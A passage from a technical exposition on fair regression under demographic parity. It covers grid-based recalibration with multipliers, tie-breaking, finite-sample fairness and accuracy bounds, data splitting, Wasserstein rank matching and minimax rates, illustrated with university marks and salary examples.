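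A university without unlabelled records can set aside part of its labelled data to recalibrate with, ignoring the marks. Charpentier and colleagues did the same with US crime data, using 60 per cent for training and 20 per cent for recalibration.

### Clipping and breaking ties

Clipping η̂ doesn't reduce accuracy, for the same reason that clipping f* doesn't, but it requires a known M. Marks have a maximum by definition. Salaries don't, and if M is set too high, some grid values are wasted on outcomes that never occur. In their 2024 paper, Chzhen and colleagues call the need for a known bound the main theoretical limitation of the approach.

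The guarantees also assume that η̂, like η, satisfies the continuity condition, so no two people in a group have the same η̂. At most one person in the group can then be tied between any pair of grid values, so at most 2L people can be tied between q_ℓ and some other value. At the minimum of Ĥ, the proportions of the two groups assigned q_ℓ in the unlabelled sample therefore differ by at most 2L/N_1 + 2L/N_−1. With 2,500 women, 2,500 men and L = 8, this bound is about 1.3 percentage points.

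A single decision tree breaks this condition, and everyone in a leaf moves from one grid value to another together. A forest of 1,000 trees, like the one Chzhen and colleagues used, has far fewer tied predictions. They consider the condition of little concern in practice.

The usual remedy, as with the localized constraints, is to add a tiny amount of random noise. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, add to each output a random number drawn uniformly from [−σ, σ], and suggest σ = 0.00001. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, add separate noise to the score of each class and argue that this makes the fairness correction more accurate in both theory and practice. The university must add the noise when it computes the multipliers and when it predicts. It would be sensible to store each student's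 random number so that a second request gives the same forecast.

Charpentier and colleagues add the noise before clipping, which can reintroduce ties because everyone whose noisy value exceeds M ends up at exactly M. Clipping first avoids this, and an output that exceeds M by 0.00001 does no harm.

### When nearly minimal multipliers are not nearly fair

The published error bounds assume that λ̂ minimises Ĥ exactly, but the algorithm only brings Ĥ within ε of its minimum. A referee objected in the published NeurIPS reviews that this is not enough, because parity between the groups depends on the slopes of the objective, which can be large even when its value is close to the minimum.

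The function |x| is the simplest case. Its minimum is 0, at x = 0. Its slope is 1 at every positive x, even at x = 0.001, where the function is only 0.001 above its minimum.

Ties give Ĥ the same shape. Suppose a fifth of the women have exactly the same η̂, and at the best multipliers the predictions 23 and 23.5 are tied for them. If the multiplier for 23.5 is slightly too high, all of them get 23.5, and if it is slightly too low, all of them get 23. The slope of Ĥ jumps by 0.2 between the two cases, so in at least one of them the share of women at 23.5 differs from the share of men by 10 points or more, even though Ĥ itself barely changes.

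Tie-breaking noise removes the jump in theory but hardly helps a search that stops early. To split these women correctly, the search must place the cut point between 23 and 23.5 inside a band of η̂ only 0.00002 marks wide. With groups of equal size, the multipliers must then be accurate to about 0.00001 and Ĥ to about 0.000002 squared marks, so an ε of 0.1 is far too large.

Smoothing does help, because it rounds off the kink. Since |x| is the maximum of x and −x, the log-sum-exp turns it into β log cosh(x/β). With β = 0.01, the slope at x = 0.001 is about 0.1 instead of 1, and at x = 0.0001 it is 0.01. More generally, a smooth convex function satisfies

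‖slopes‖² ≤ 2C × (distance above the minimum),

where C limits how fast the slopes can change. For Ĥ_β, C is 2/β. With β = 0.01, multipliers that bring Ĥ_β within one millionth of its minimum leave every slope at 0.02 or less.

The slopes of Ĥ_β compare the groups' average weights, however, while step 4 gives each person only the value with the largest weight. Smoothing therefore helps only if step 4 instead draws each person's prediction at random, choosing q_ℓ with probability w_ℓ. The slope of Ĥ_β in λ_ℓ is then exactly the difference between the groups' expected shares of q_ℓ in the unlabelled sample, so small slopes mean near parity in that sample.

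In the earlier example where everyone in group 1 is tied between −0.25 and 0.25, the original step 4 gives them all the smaller value, which leaves a TV distance of 0.5. The randomised version reduces this distance to zero.

Randomising adds at most 2β log(2L+1) to the squared error at the smoothed minimum, or 0.06 in the case above. It can also give two identical students different forecasts.

After reading the authors' reply, the referee still considered the gap important and urged them to discuss it in the paper. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer likewise asked for comments on when the results hold, "to avoid future misuse". The theorems in the published version explicitly assume an exact minimiser. The inequality above would not have closed the gap well, because its constant grows as β shrinks, and β must shrink as the data grow for the smoothing error to disappear. Two of the authors and a new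 colleague therefore designed their 2024 algorithm, for prediction without the sensitive attribute, to control the slopes directly.

A university that prefers the deterministic step 4 can check for the problem by applying the finished predictor to the unlabelled sample and comparing how often women and men receive each grid value. Differences well above 2L/N_1 + 2L/N_−1 mean that the search stopped too early, that β was too large or that the model's outputs have too many ties. More search steps, a smaller β or a little more noise will usually reduce the differences, and none of these changes requires recorded marks.

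## What the accuracy and fairness bounds guarantee

Comparing how often each group receives each grid value in the unlabelled sample checks parity only for the people in that sample. The university also wants parity and accuracy for future students, and Chzhen and colleagues prove one bound for parity and another for accuracy.

The fairness bound limits the TV distance between the two groups' predictions in the whole population:

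E[TV] ≤ C Σ_s √(L / (p_s N)).

The expectation averages over the random draw of the samples. Since p_s N is the expected number of unlabelled people in group s, the bound is small when both groups have many unlabelled people per grid value. C is a universal constant, so it is the same for every dataset, model, L and N. Chzhen and colleagues don't give its value.

The accuracy bound limits the excess risk, which is how much larger the predictor's squared risk is than that of the ideal fair predictor f*:

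E[R(ĝ)] − R(f*) ≤ C M² Σ_s ( L/√(p_s N) + 1/(2L) ) + 8M · E‖η̂ − η‖₁.

Here C is another unspecified constant, and ‖η̂ − η‖₁ is the base model's average absolute error, E|η̂(X, S) − η(X, S)|. The term L/√(p_s N) arises because we choose the multipliers using a finite sample. The term 1/(2L) comes from the grid and sums to 1/L over the two groups.

### Why parity in the sample carries over to the population

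The proof of the fairness bound starts from the unlabelled sample. If nobody were tied between two grid values, the groups' shares in that sample would match exactly at the minimum of Ĥ. With ties, the minimum guarantees a match only if each tied person can be split between the tied values in suitable proportions. The predictor gives each person a single value, so the shares can differ, but by at most the share of tied people.

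The earlier bound of 2L/N_1 + 2L/N_−1 on the mismatch at a single grid value also holds for any set of grid values. This is because the best grid value changes at no more than 2L points as η̂ increases, and at most one person per group has an η̂ equal to each of these points.

Chzhen and colleagues count ties once for each grid value in the set, which adds a term of L²/(p_s N) to the theorem in their appendix. They leave this term out of the main text. It is usually smaller than the main term, √(L/(p_s N)), but exceeds it once L³ exceeds p_s N. With N = 10,000 and L = 10, the extra term is 0.02 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.1 for a group that makes up 10 per cent, where it equals the main term. Counting each tied person only once replaces the extra term with a multiple of L/(p_s N), which is smaller than its square root, the main term, whenever L/(p_s N) is below 1.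 If L/(p_s N) is above 1, the bound is trivial because a TV distance can't exceed 1. The shorter formula in the main text is therefore correct for every L.

The next step goes from the sample to the population. This is easy for one fixed set of students, such as women with η̂ between 22 and 23. With 2,500 women in the sample, the sample share has a standard error of at most one percentage point. But the method sets its cut points using the same sample, so it may produce intervals where the sample is unrepresentative. The proof therefore needs to bound the error for the worst set the method could have chosen.

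The shape of these sets makes such a limit possible. Within a group, each grid value goes to the people whose η̂ lies in one interval, so a person's prediction falls in a set C exactly when their η̂ lies in a union of at most 2L+1 intervals. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the richness of such a family as the largest number of points from which it can pick out every subset. Two intervals can pick out any subset of four points on a line, but not the first, third and fifth of five points, which takes three intervals. Unions of k intervals have VC dimension 2k, which here gives 4L+2.

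A classical theorem bounds the expected error for the worst set in a family by a constant times √(VC dimension / sample size). Substituting 4L+2 for the VC dimension and using the group's sample size gives √(L/(p_s N)), up to a constant.

This argument holds however inaccurate η̂ is, because it uses the base model only to give each person a score. Suppose the university predicted marks from students' heights. Men are taller on average, so the raw predictions would differ a lot between the groups. Recalibration would still bring the groups to parity as reliably as it does for a good model, but the forecasts would be useless.

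The fairness bound is the same whether the model being corrected is a forest of 1,000 trees or a straight line. One of the NeurIPS referees called this a strength, since much of the earlier work on post-processing assumed that the model was already the ideal one. Bounds for training under the fairness constraint usually depend on how rich the family of models is.

### Why accuracy also needs a good base model

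The best fair predictor on the grid, g*_L, is the one closest to η, but the method only has η̂. For any grid value q,

(η − q)² − (η̂ − q)² = (η − η̂)(η + η̂ − 2q),

and the last factor is never larger than 4M in size. Measuring distance from η̂ instead of η therefore changes the average squared distance by at most 4M‖η̂ − η‖₁. The proof makes this switch twice, once for ĝ and once for g*_L, which is where the 8M comes from. Replacing the group shares p_s with their estimates costs another 8M² Σ_s |p̂_s − p_s|, which is of order M²/√N and smaller than the other sampling errors.

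What remains is the effect of imperfect parity. Write d_ℓ for the difference between the groups in the share that receives q_ℓ, group 1 minus group −1. The recalibrated predictor gives each person the value with the lowest cost, and that cost includes the multipliers. No fair predictor can have a smaller squared distance than the average of these lowest costs. The squared distance of ĝ itself is that average plus

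Σ_ℓ λ̂_ℓ d_ℓ,

so each multiplier is a price on the disparity that remains at its grid value.

The multipliers lie between 0 and 4M², by the same argument as for λ*. Chzhen and colleagues then bound each |d_ℓ| separately. The fairness bound for a single grid value is of order 1/√(p_s N), so summing over the 2L+1 grid values and applying the bound on the multipliers gives the M²L/√(p_s N) term in the theorem. Adding the grid error from the earlier comparison of g*_L with f* completes the bound.

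Bounding the sum one grid value at a time gives a looser result than necessary. The d_ℓ add up to zero and their positive parts add up to the TV distance, so the sum is at most 4M² times the TV distance. The fairness bound then gives an error of order M²√(L/(p_s N)), smaller than the published term by a factor of √L.

Adding unlabelled data doesn't shrink the ‖η̂ − η‖₁ term. If the base model is wrong, more unlabelled data only brings ĝ closer to the best fair version of that wrong model. But the factor 8M greatly overstates the extra error in ordinary cases. Suppose the university's model predicts half a mark too high for everyone. With M = 15, the bound allows for 8 × 15 × 0.5 = 60 squared marks of extra error, whereas the actual increase on a fine grid is about 0.25.

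Chzhen and colleagues point out that this term depends on the total number of labelled examples, not on the size of the smaller group. This is because it averages over the whole population, which can hide large errors in a small group. A model that is off by 0.2 marks for 90 per cent of students and by 2 marks for the other 10 per cent has an average error of 0.38, so the accuracy bound could look good even though the model predicts poorly for the smaller group, and checking parity wouldn't reveal the problem either.

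### How fast the bounds shrink

A finer grid lowers 1/L and raises L/√N. The two are equal when L = N^(1/4), the value Chzhen and colleagues recommend. With this L, the sampling and grid errors in the accuracy bound shrink like N^(−1/4), and the fairness bound shrinks like √(N^(1/4)/N) = N^(−3/8). The table gives one group's contribution to each bound, before multiplying by C or M².

| N | L | Fairness term, 50% share | Fairness term, 10% share | Accuracy term L/√(p_s N), 50% share | Accuracy term L/√(p_s N), 10% share |
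|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | 5 | 0.126 | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 160,000 | 20 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.158 |

Each row has 16 times as much data as the one above, which halves a term that shrinks like N^(−1/4) and divides the fairness terms by about 2.8.

Both bounds are weaker when a group is small. A group with 10 per cent of the population contributes √5, or about 2.2, times as much to them as a group with half. A coarser grid helps when a group is small. Chzhen and colleagues remark that letting L depend on the estimated group shares would replace p_s² N by p_s N in their accuracy rate, though they omit the proof because it is much more technical. With N = 10,000 and a 10 per cent group, reducing L from 10 to about 5.6 lowers the sum of the sampling and grid terms from 0.52 to 0.41.

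The paper also leaves open whether its bounds are optimal, and the rates can in fact be improved. The factor of √L is loose, and so is the grid error, because rounding the ideal predictor to the nearest grid value adds at most M²/(4L²) rather than a term of order M²/L. Balancing √(L/N) against 1/L² gives L = N^(1/5), and the fairness bound and the sampling and grid errors in the accuracy bound then all shrink like N^(−2/5). Halving them takes 5.7 times the data instead of 16 times. Neither rule for choosing L determines a suitable grid for a particular dataset, since N^(1/5) would leave a university with 10,000 students only 13 possible marks. Results on the best achievable (minimax) rate exist for the method that matches ranks across groups.

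### Rates, not certificates

The referee who praised the fairness bound also asked how large C is, and the published theorem doesn't give its value. With N = 10,000, L = 10 and equal groups, the two fairness terms add up to 0.089. The bound would be 0.18 if C were 2, and 0.89 if C were 10, which is hardly better than no guarantee. For accuracy, the terms from the grid and the unlabelled sample add up to 0.38, which becomes 86 squared marks when multiplied by M² = 225, before multiplying by C. By comparison, predicting 15 for everyone gives an error of at most 225, and the random forest on the Genoa data had an error of 1.31. The university therefore can't use the bounds as numerical guarantees, but they do show that both errors vanish as the data grow, and how L, N and the group shares affect them.

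The bounds also hold only on average over samples, so an unlucky sample could do worse. Charpentier and colleagues give versions for their localized constraints that hold with any chosen probability 1 − δ. These add a term √(log(1/δ)/N), which is about 0.017 for N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, but their constant is unspecified too. A certificate would let the user fix the limit in advance. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) provides one for classification. The user picks a tolerated disparity α and a failure probability, and the disparity of the post-processed classifier exceeds α with at most that probability, whatever the distribution of the data.

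Something similar is within reach for the grid method if the university cares about cut-offs, that is, about the KS distance. The students whose prediction is at or below a given grid value are those whose η̂ is below a single cut point. A half-line in each group takes the place of the union of intervals, and L drops out. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Charpentier and colleagues suggest for their thresholds, covers all half-lines at once: the largest gap between the sample and population shares exceeds √(ln(2/δ)/(2N_s)) with probability at most δ. Allowing δ = 0.025 for each group gives, for at least 95 samples in 100,

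KS in the population ≤ KS in the unlabelled sample + Σ_s √(2.19/N_s).

For N = 10,000 the sum is 0.042 with equal groups and 0.062 when one group has a 10 per cent share. This inequality holds for any multipliers, including those from a search that stopped early, because it covers every cut point the search could produce. It doesn't extend to the TV distance, which also depends on sets made up of many narrow bands.

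### What the assumptions are for

The assumption that outcomes are bounded by M matters only for accuracy, because the fairness bound doesn't contain M. In the accuracy bound, M² multiplies the grid and sampling errors, so setting M to twice the necessary value quadruples them. If outcomes are unbounded, the multipliers have no upper bound and the argument about them fails. If M is set too low, clipping gives everyone above M the same η̂.

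Such ties affect both bounds. In the earlier example, where a fifth of the women shared one η̂, the number of tied people would grow in proportion to the sample size, and a disparity of up to 0.2 could persist however much data the university collected. The accuracy bound also assumes that η itself has no ties, because the formula for g*_L relies on that assumption.

The guarantees also assume that the population stays the same between recalibration and use, but a small change can increase the disparity only slightly. If the distribution of η̂ among women shifts by 0.05 in total variation (TV) distance between intakes, and the distribution among men doesn't change, the disparity rises by at most 0.05.

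Both theorems also require an exact minimiser of Ĥ, which the search doesn't find. The 2024 algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues removes this requirement by controlling the slopes. Its fairness and accuracy errors both shrink like 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of unlabelled examples. The fairness rate can't be compared directly with N^(−3/8) because it uses a different measure of disparity, the square root of the sum of squared gaps over the grid values. The theory uses about 2√T grid values, and small gaps at so many values can add up to a TV distance of order T^(−1/4). The 2020 bound √(L/N) gives the same order for a grid that fine.

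### One dataset for both steps

The remaining assumption is that the unlabelled sample is independent of the data used to fit η̂. Chzhen and colleagues could count intervals on a line because the line was fixed before they drew the unlabelled sample. If the same students determine both η̂ and the multipliers, the proof has to cover every set of students that any possible fitted model could select. For a flexible model, that family of sets can be rich enough to fit the sample perfectly, and then the VC argument gives no bound.

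The problem goes beyond the proof, as an example shows. Suppose η has the same distribution for women and men, normal with a standard deviation of 2 marks, so there is no disparity to correct. Marks vary around η with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 3 for men. An overfitted model predicts η for new students, but its fitted values for its training students include 60 per cent of each student's deviation from η. These fitted values have standard deviations of about 2.1 for women and 2.7 for men.

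Recalibrating on them brings both groups to about 2.4, by stretching the women's predictions by 14 per cent and compressing the men's by 11 per cent. The same correction creates a KS distance of about 0.06 for new students, whose predictions were already equal. More data doesn't help if the model keeps overfitting to the same degree. Reusing the data did little harm in the law school test, which suggests that a forest with many trees is much less extreme than this, but the theorems don't cover that case.

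Later papers that build on the method still use separate data for regression and recalibration. Charpentier and colleagues, including two of the 2020 authors, assume two independent samples, and the 2024 algorithm fits its models on a separate labelled set. Passing over the same unlabelled data several times improved that algorithm's results in practice, but this reuses data only within the recalibration step. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) starts from a single labelled dataset and uses one half for the regression and the other for the fairness correction.

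Splitting the sample in half preserves the rates because it changes only the constants. Nobody in this line of work has shown how to use every record for both fitting and recalibration without losing the guarantee. Splitting hurts most when labelled data are scarce. For example, a university with 600 graded students would have to fit its model on 300 of them.

Cross-fitting is a natural candidate. The university would divide its students into five parts, fit five models that each leave out one part, and use each model's outputs on the part it hasn't seen. This worked well on a related problem, making predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared the options using 200 labelled examples and a flexible tree-based model. Average calibration error was 0.33 when the data were reused, 0.096 with a half-and-half split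 and 0.076 with five-fold cross-fitting, which also had the highest accuracy. These figures don't transfer to demographic parity, but reusing the data fails for the same reason in both problems.

For fair regression, the difficulty is combining the five models. Each one satisfies the conditions of the theorems when recalibrated on the fifth of the data it left out. But averaging their forecasts for a student can undo parity, because the forecasts may agree more closely for one group than for the other, which gives the averages different spreads. Picking one of the five models at random for each student preserves the guarantee. The mixture's TV distance is at most the average of the five, and its squared risk equals the average. The fairness terms are √5 times those for recalibrating on the whole dataset, compared with √2 times for a half-and-half split, but each model trains on 80 per cent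 of the labelled students instead of 50 per cent. Two identical students could also get different forecasts, unless the university fixes the choice of model by something like school type, which would bring its own differences between groups.

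## Recalibrating by matching ranks across groups

The grid method rounds every prediction and needs an iterative search for its 2L+1 multipliers. In the same year, Chzhen and colleagues also published a method that needs neither a grid nor a search, in their paper on Wasserstein barycentres. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020) found the same formula independently in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*.

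The method corrects a prediction by way of the person's rank within their own group. Suppose a firm sets starting salaries from a model of market pay, in thousands. Group 1 makes up a quarter of the applicants and group 2 the rest. The model predicts 40 for someone in group 1, which puts them above 30 per cent of that group. The person at the same rank in group 2 has a prediction of 48. Both receive the average of the two numbers, weighted by the group shares:

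0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 48 = 46.

The salary of the person from group 1, the smaller group, rises by 6, and that of the person from group 2 falls by 2. Chzhen and colleagues point out that the pair now costs the firm 92 instead of 88. But the total payroll doesn't change, because group 2 has three people at this rank for every one in group 1, and 6 − 3 × 2 = 0. The changes cancel in the same way at every rank, so the average fair prediction always equals the average of η.

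### Deriving the formula

Number the groups 1, 2 and so on, since the method works for any number of them. Let F_s(t) be the share of group s with η at most t, and let Q_s(u) be the value of η at rank u in that group. The most accurate fair predictor is

f*(x, s) = Σ_{s'} p_{s'} Q_{s'}(F_s(η(x, s))).

To see why, take any fair predictor f. Its predictions have the same distribution, ν, in every group, so choosing f means choosing ν and deciding who gets which value. Suppose two people in a group have η of 20 and 24, and the values to hand out are 21 and 25. Handing them out in order gives squared distances of 1 + 1 = 2, and the opposite order gives 25 + 9 = 34. For any a < b and c < d, the opposite order costs 2(b − a)(d − c) more. The best f therefore preserves the order of η within each group, and its average squared distance from η in group s is

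∫₀¹ (Q_s(u) − Q_ν(u))² du,

where Q_ν(u) is the value of ν at rank u. This integral is the squared Wasserstein distance between ν and the group's distribution of η, the least average squared movement that turns one distribution into the other.

We choose ν to minimise the average distance over all groups, which is the integral of Σ_s p_s (Q_s(u) − Q_ν(u))² over u. We can minimise this sum separately at each rank u, which gives the weighted mean Q_ν(u) = Σ_s p_s Q_s(u). This mean never falls as u rises, so it defines a distribution, the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions.

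We still need a predictor that produces this distribution. If no single value of η has positive probability, ranks are uniform between 0 and 1 in every group. Giving everyone at rank u the weighted mean for that rank therefore yields the same distribution in each group. The formula above gives this predictor.

The derivation also yields a formula for the price of parity. With two groups it is

p_1 p_2 ∫₀¹ (Q_1(u) − Q_2(u))² du.

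In the earlier example of two uniform groups, the gap is 1 at every rank, and parity raises the mean squared error by at least 0.25. A university can estimate this minimum increase from η̂ and unlabelled data before it corrects any predictions. If the groups are equal in size and women's predictions are one mark above men's at every rank, the minimum increase is 0.25 squared marks. If women's predictions are instead ten marks higher at a tenth of the ranks and equal to men's elsewhere, the average gap is the same but the minimum increase is 2.5 squared marks.

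As on the grid, the formula can fail when many people share the same η. Le Gouic and colleagues show that the increase in error given above is still a lower bound then. In the earlier example where everyone in group 1 had η = 0, the bound is 0.0625, which the randomised predictor achieved.

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the result from squared error to other losses, including those for yes/no outcomes and counts. The value with the smallest expected loss then replaces the weighted mean as the fair prediction at each rank. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, keep the ranks but narrow the gap between the groups' values without closing it.

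### The algorithm

The formula contains η, the group shares and each group's distribution of η. As in the grid method, only η requires outcomes.

1. Fit a regression model η̂ to the labelled examples.
2. In each group, split the unlabelled people into two halves, one for looking up ranks and one for looking up values.
3. Apply η̂ to everyone, add a tiny random number to each output to break ties, and sort each half.
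4. For a new person in group s, compute η̂(x, s), add a tiny random number, and find the share u of the group's rank half that lies at or below the result.
5. In every group's value half, find the number at rank u. Average these numbers, weighted by the estimated group shares.

Suppose the firm has unlabelled records for 1,000 people in group 1 and 3,000 in group 2, so each half of group 1 has 500 records and each half of group 2 has 1,500. A new applicant from group 1 has a prediction of 40, which is above 150 of the 500 in the rank half, so u = 0.3. Suppose the 150th of the 500 sorted numbers in group 1's value half is 40.4, and the 450th of the 1,500 in group 2's value half is 48. The applicant's recalibrated prediction is 0.25 × 40.4 + 0.75 × 48 = 46.1.

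The only setting to tune is the size of the tie-breaking noise. Sorting the predictions for 5,000 students takes tens of thousands of comparisons, whereas the grid search takes 3.8 billion exponentials at the step count in its theorem. After sorting, each new prediction takes a search of about a dozen steps. However, the university must keep the sorted lists, which contain a prediction for every student in the unlabelled sample.

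### How much disparity remains

Chzhen and colleagues prove two fairness bounds, both valid for any distribution of the data and any base model. In the first, the probabilities average over the random draw of the samples as well as over new people. The KS distance between groups s and s' is then at most

2 / (min(N_s, N_s') + 2),

and exactly zero if the two samples have the same size. The reason is that a new person's score is equally likely to land in any position among the sorted scores of their group's rank half. With equal halves, this makes the distribution of ranks identical in the two groups.

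This bound is less useful than it looks, because the university draws only one unlabelled sample. That sample may favour women, and another might have favoured men, and the averaging lets the two cancel. The other bound measures the KS distance for each sample before averaging:

E[KS] ≤ 6 / √(min(N_s, N_s') + 1).

With 5,000 people per group the limit is 0.085, and with 1,000 it is 0.19.

The proof compares a person's estimated rank with their true rank. For group s, let D_s be the largest gap between the cumulative distribution function of the rank half and that of the population. The two ranks differ by at most D_s. True ranks are uniform, so the share of group s with an estimated rank of at most t lies between t − D_s and t + D_s, and the KS distance is at most the sum of the two groups' gaps. The rank half has N_s/2 people, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the expected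 value of D_s by √(π/N_s). For two groups of N people each, the expected KS distance is therefore at most 2√(π/N), or about 3.5/√N. The published proof counts each gap twice, so its constant is larger.

Even the sharper bound overstates the usual disparity. For large samples of equal size, the average KS distance is about 1.74/√N.

| Unlabelled people per group | Published bound | Sharper bound | Approximate average |
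|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 20,000 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

This argument holds without the split into halves. A university that cares mostly about parity could look up ranks in all its records, which divides the last two columns by √2. The split matters for the bound that averages over samples and for the accuracy bound, because both proofs need ranks that are independent of the values.

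The TV distance, by contrast, does not shrink as the samples grow. The method outputs only as many distinct values as there are people in a group's rank half, and each value goes to everyone whose score falls between two neighbouring people in that half. The share of the population between two neighbours is random and varies independently in the two groups. Adding up the differences gives a TV distance of about 0.5 for groups with samples of equal size. For the firm with 1,000 and 3,000 records it is about 0.75, because most of the values that group 2 receives never occur in group 1.

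As with the half-step shift, this hardly matters for cut-offs, but software could use it to infer something about the group. Rounding the final prediction removes most of the problem. If predictions are rounded to the nearest half mark, each output again corresponds to one interval of η̂ in each group, so the argument behind the grid method applies and the TV distance shrinks like √(L/N). This rounding adds about 0.02 squared marks of error.

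### Accuracy, and how the two methods compare

The accuracy bound limits the average absolute distance between the estimate ĝ and the ideal fair predictor f*. With G groups it is

E|ĝ − f*| ≤ C · max( b_n^(−1/2), Σ_s p_s/√N_s, √(G/N) ).

b_n describes how fast the base model improves with labelled data. For linear regression with a fixed number of features, it is proportional to n. The other two terms arise because the groups' distributions and shares are unknown. With 10,000 unlabelled people and two equal groups, both are 0.014. If one group has a 10 per cent share, the middle term is 0.013, so a small group barely affects average accuracy. But the fairness bound rises from 0.085 to 0.19, because it depends on the smaller group's sample size.

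This bound needs stronger assumptions about the data than the fairness bounds do. In each group, η must have a density that stays between two positive limits. The lower limit rules out gaps and thin tails, but real marks thin out towards both ends of the scale. Chzhen and colleagues call this condition rather strong. They expect that a condition on the moments of η could replace it, and they got good results without it in their experiments.

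They consider the upper limit necessary. Suppose a fifth of the women have values of η within 0.01 marks of each other. An error of 0.01 in the base model can then move a woman's rank by 0.2, which shifts her prediction from, say, the 40th percentile to the 60th. The base model must also be accurate at almost every x, with large errors exponentially rare.

We can compare this bound with the one for the grid method by converting absolute distance into squared risk. If all predictions lie in [−M, M], the excess risk is at most 4M · E|ĝ − f*|. The part of the excess risk that comes from unlabelled data therefore shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/2).

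| | Grid method | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One of 2L+1 values | Nearly continuous |
| Distance with a guarantee | TV | KS |
| Fairness rate | N^(−3/8) with L = N^(1/4) | N^(−1/2) |
| Constant in the fairness bound | Unspecified | 6 |
| Excess risk from unlabelled data | N^(−1/4) as published, N^(−2/5) with a sharper argument | N^(−1/2) |
| Conditions for accuracy | Bounded outcomes, no ties | Density between positive limits, large errors rare |
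| Computation | Iterative search | One sort |
| Stored for prediction | 2L+1 multipliers and the group shares | N sorted predictions and the group shares |

Rank matching has a faster fairness rate partly because the rate is measured in the weaker KS distance. The grid method's KS distance also shrinks like N^(−1/2), by the bound for cut-offs in the previous section. Rank matching does improve accuracy, because it has no grid to trade off against sampling error. Since sorting is exact, it also avoids the problem of multipliers that nearly minimize the objective without making the predictions nearly fair.

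### Can post-processing be optimal?

A method that trains first and corrects afterwards might miss information that a method designed for fairness from the start would use. The usual test is to compare its worst-case error with the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

A fair method can't beat ordinary regression in the worst case, because the groups may have identical distributions. In that case η is already fair, so f* = η, and estimating f* is an ordinary regression problem. Chzhen and colleagues conclude that if the base model's rate is the best possible for η, it is also the best possible for f*. Sorting and looking up is then optimal up to a constant, provided their density conditions hold and there are enough unlabelled data for the base model's error to dominate.

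Fukuchi proves a more general result for squared error. Let 𝓔_k be the minimax squared error of ordinary regression within one group from k examples. Let 𝓔̄_n be the minimax squared distance from f* among fair methods that have n labelled examples in total, n_s of them in group s. Then

𝓔_n ≤ 𝓔̄_n ≤ C [ K² Σ_s p_s 𝓔_{n_s} + (ñ / ln ñ)^(−α/(α+β)) ], with ñ = min_s n_s/p_s.

The first term on the right is the error of the base model, and the last is the error in estimating the correction. If the last term is smaller than the first and every group makes up a non-negligible fraction of the data, fair regression has the same convergence rate as ordinary regression.

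The numbers α and β describe how hard it is to estimate the correction, the maps that turn η into f* in each group. Fukuchi approximates the possible maps by a sequence of ever larger families. The j-th family must come within a squared distance of order 2^(−αj) of every possible map. The logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the family may grow no faster than 2^(βj) ln(1/ε). A large α and a small β make the correction easier to learn.

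The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Outcomes are bounded, the group shares are known, and η has a density in each group.
- The model allows every combination of its possible outcome distributions and feature distributions, and swapping the groups' distributions gives another allowed case. Fukuchi interprets this as a lack of prior knowledge about how outcomes relate to features or how the groups differ.
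- The possible regression functions in each group form a convex set, so a mixture of two of them is also possible.
- The correction stretches or shrinks distances between predictions by at most a factor K.
- In each group, the variance of any smooth function of η is at most a constant times its average squared slope (a Poincaré-type inequality). This rules out a group whose values of η form two separate clusters, because a function that changes only in the gap between them would have a variance but no slope.

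The factor K² appears because stretching the predictions also stretches their errors. Suppose η has a standard deviation of 1 mark for women and 3 for men, and the two groups have the same size and the same shape of distribution. The fair distribution then has a standard deviation of 2 marks, so the correction doubles the distance between any two women's predictions. It also doubles the base model's errors for women, which quadruples their squared error.

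To get a sense of the rates, suppose η depends on t variables and has smoothness b (roughly, the number of derivatives). The usual rate for ordinary regression is n^(−2b/(2b+t)). If the correction has smoothness γ, then α = 2γ and β = 1, and its rate is n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)) up to logarithms. With b = γ = 2, t = 5 and n = 10,000, these are 0.017 and 0.0006 before constants. The correction has only one input, the output of the base model, which makes it much easier to learn than the regression. (Fukuchi's paper prints the exponent for regression without the factor 2 in the numerator, but its conclusion, that regression dominates when t > 1 and the smoothness is similar, matches the usual rate.)

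In this theorem, a method counts as fair if its predictor converges to an exactly fair one as the groups' samples grow, even if it leaves a large disparity at any realistic sample size. This weak definition strengthens the lower bound, because the bound applies to more methods. But it also allows an optimal method to be unfair in small samples, so optimality does not limit the disparity a university would see with 5,000 students.

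Fukuchi's algorithm is also harder to run than a sort because it finds the correction by a constrained minimisation over convex functions, one for each group. Fukuchi notes that this minimisation may be difficult to compute, and that the effect of satisfying the constraint only approximately has not yet been analysed.

Fukuchi lists weaker assumptions and possible rates faster than n^(−1/2) as advantages over the earlier bound. The assumptions are clearly weaker, because they require only a bound on the base model's expected squared error. The rates are harder to compare, because Chzhen and colleagues bound the absolute error and Fukuchi bounds the squared error, and an absolute error of order n^(−1/2) typically corresponds to a squared error of order 1/n.

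An exact rate is available for one simple model. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2022), in *Demographic Parity Constrained Minimax Optimal Regression under Linear Model*, assume that Y = ⟨β_s, X⟩ + noise, where ⟨β_s, X⟩ is a weighted sum of d features. Each group has its own coefficients β_s, and the features are normal with a group-specific mean μ_s and the same spread in every direction. Within each group η is then normal, with a standard deviation proportional to the length ‖β_s‖ of the coefficient vector. Matching ranks between normal distributions amounts to shifting and rescaling, so

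f*(x, s) = (Σ_{s'} p_{s'}‖β_{s'}‖) · ⟨β_s/‖β_s‖, x − μ_s⟩ + Σ_{s'} p_{s'}⟨β_{s'}, μ_{s'}⟩.

They prove that the minimax squared error is of order

σ² B² d G / n,

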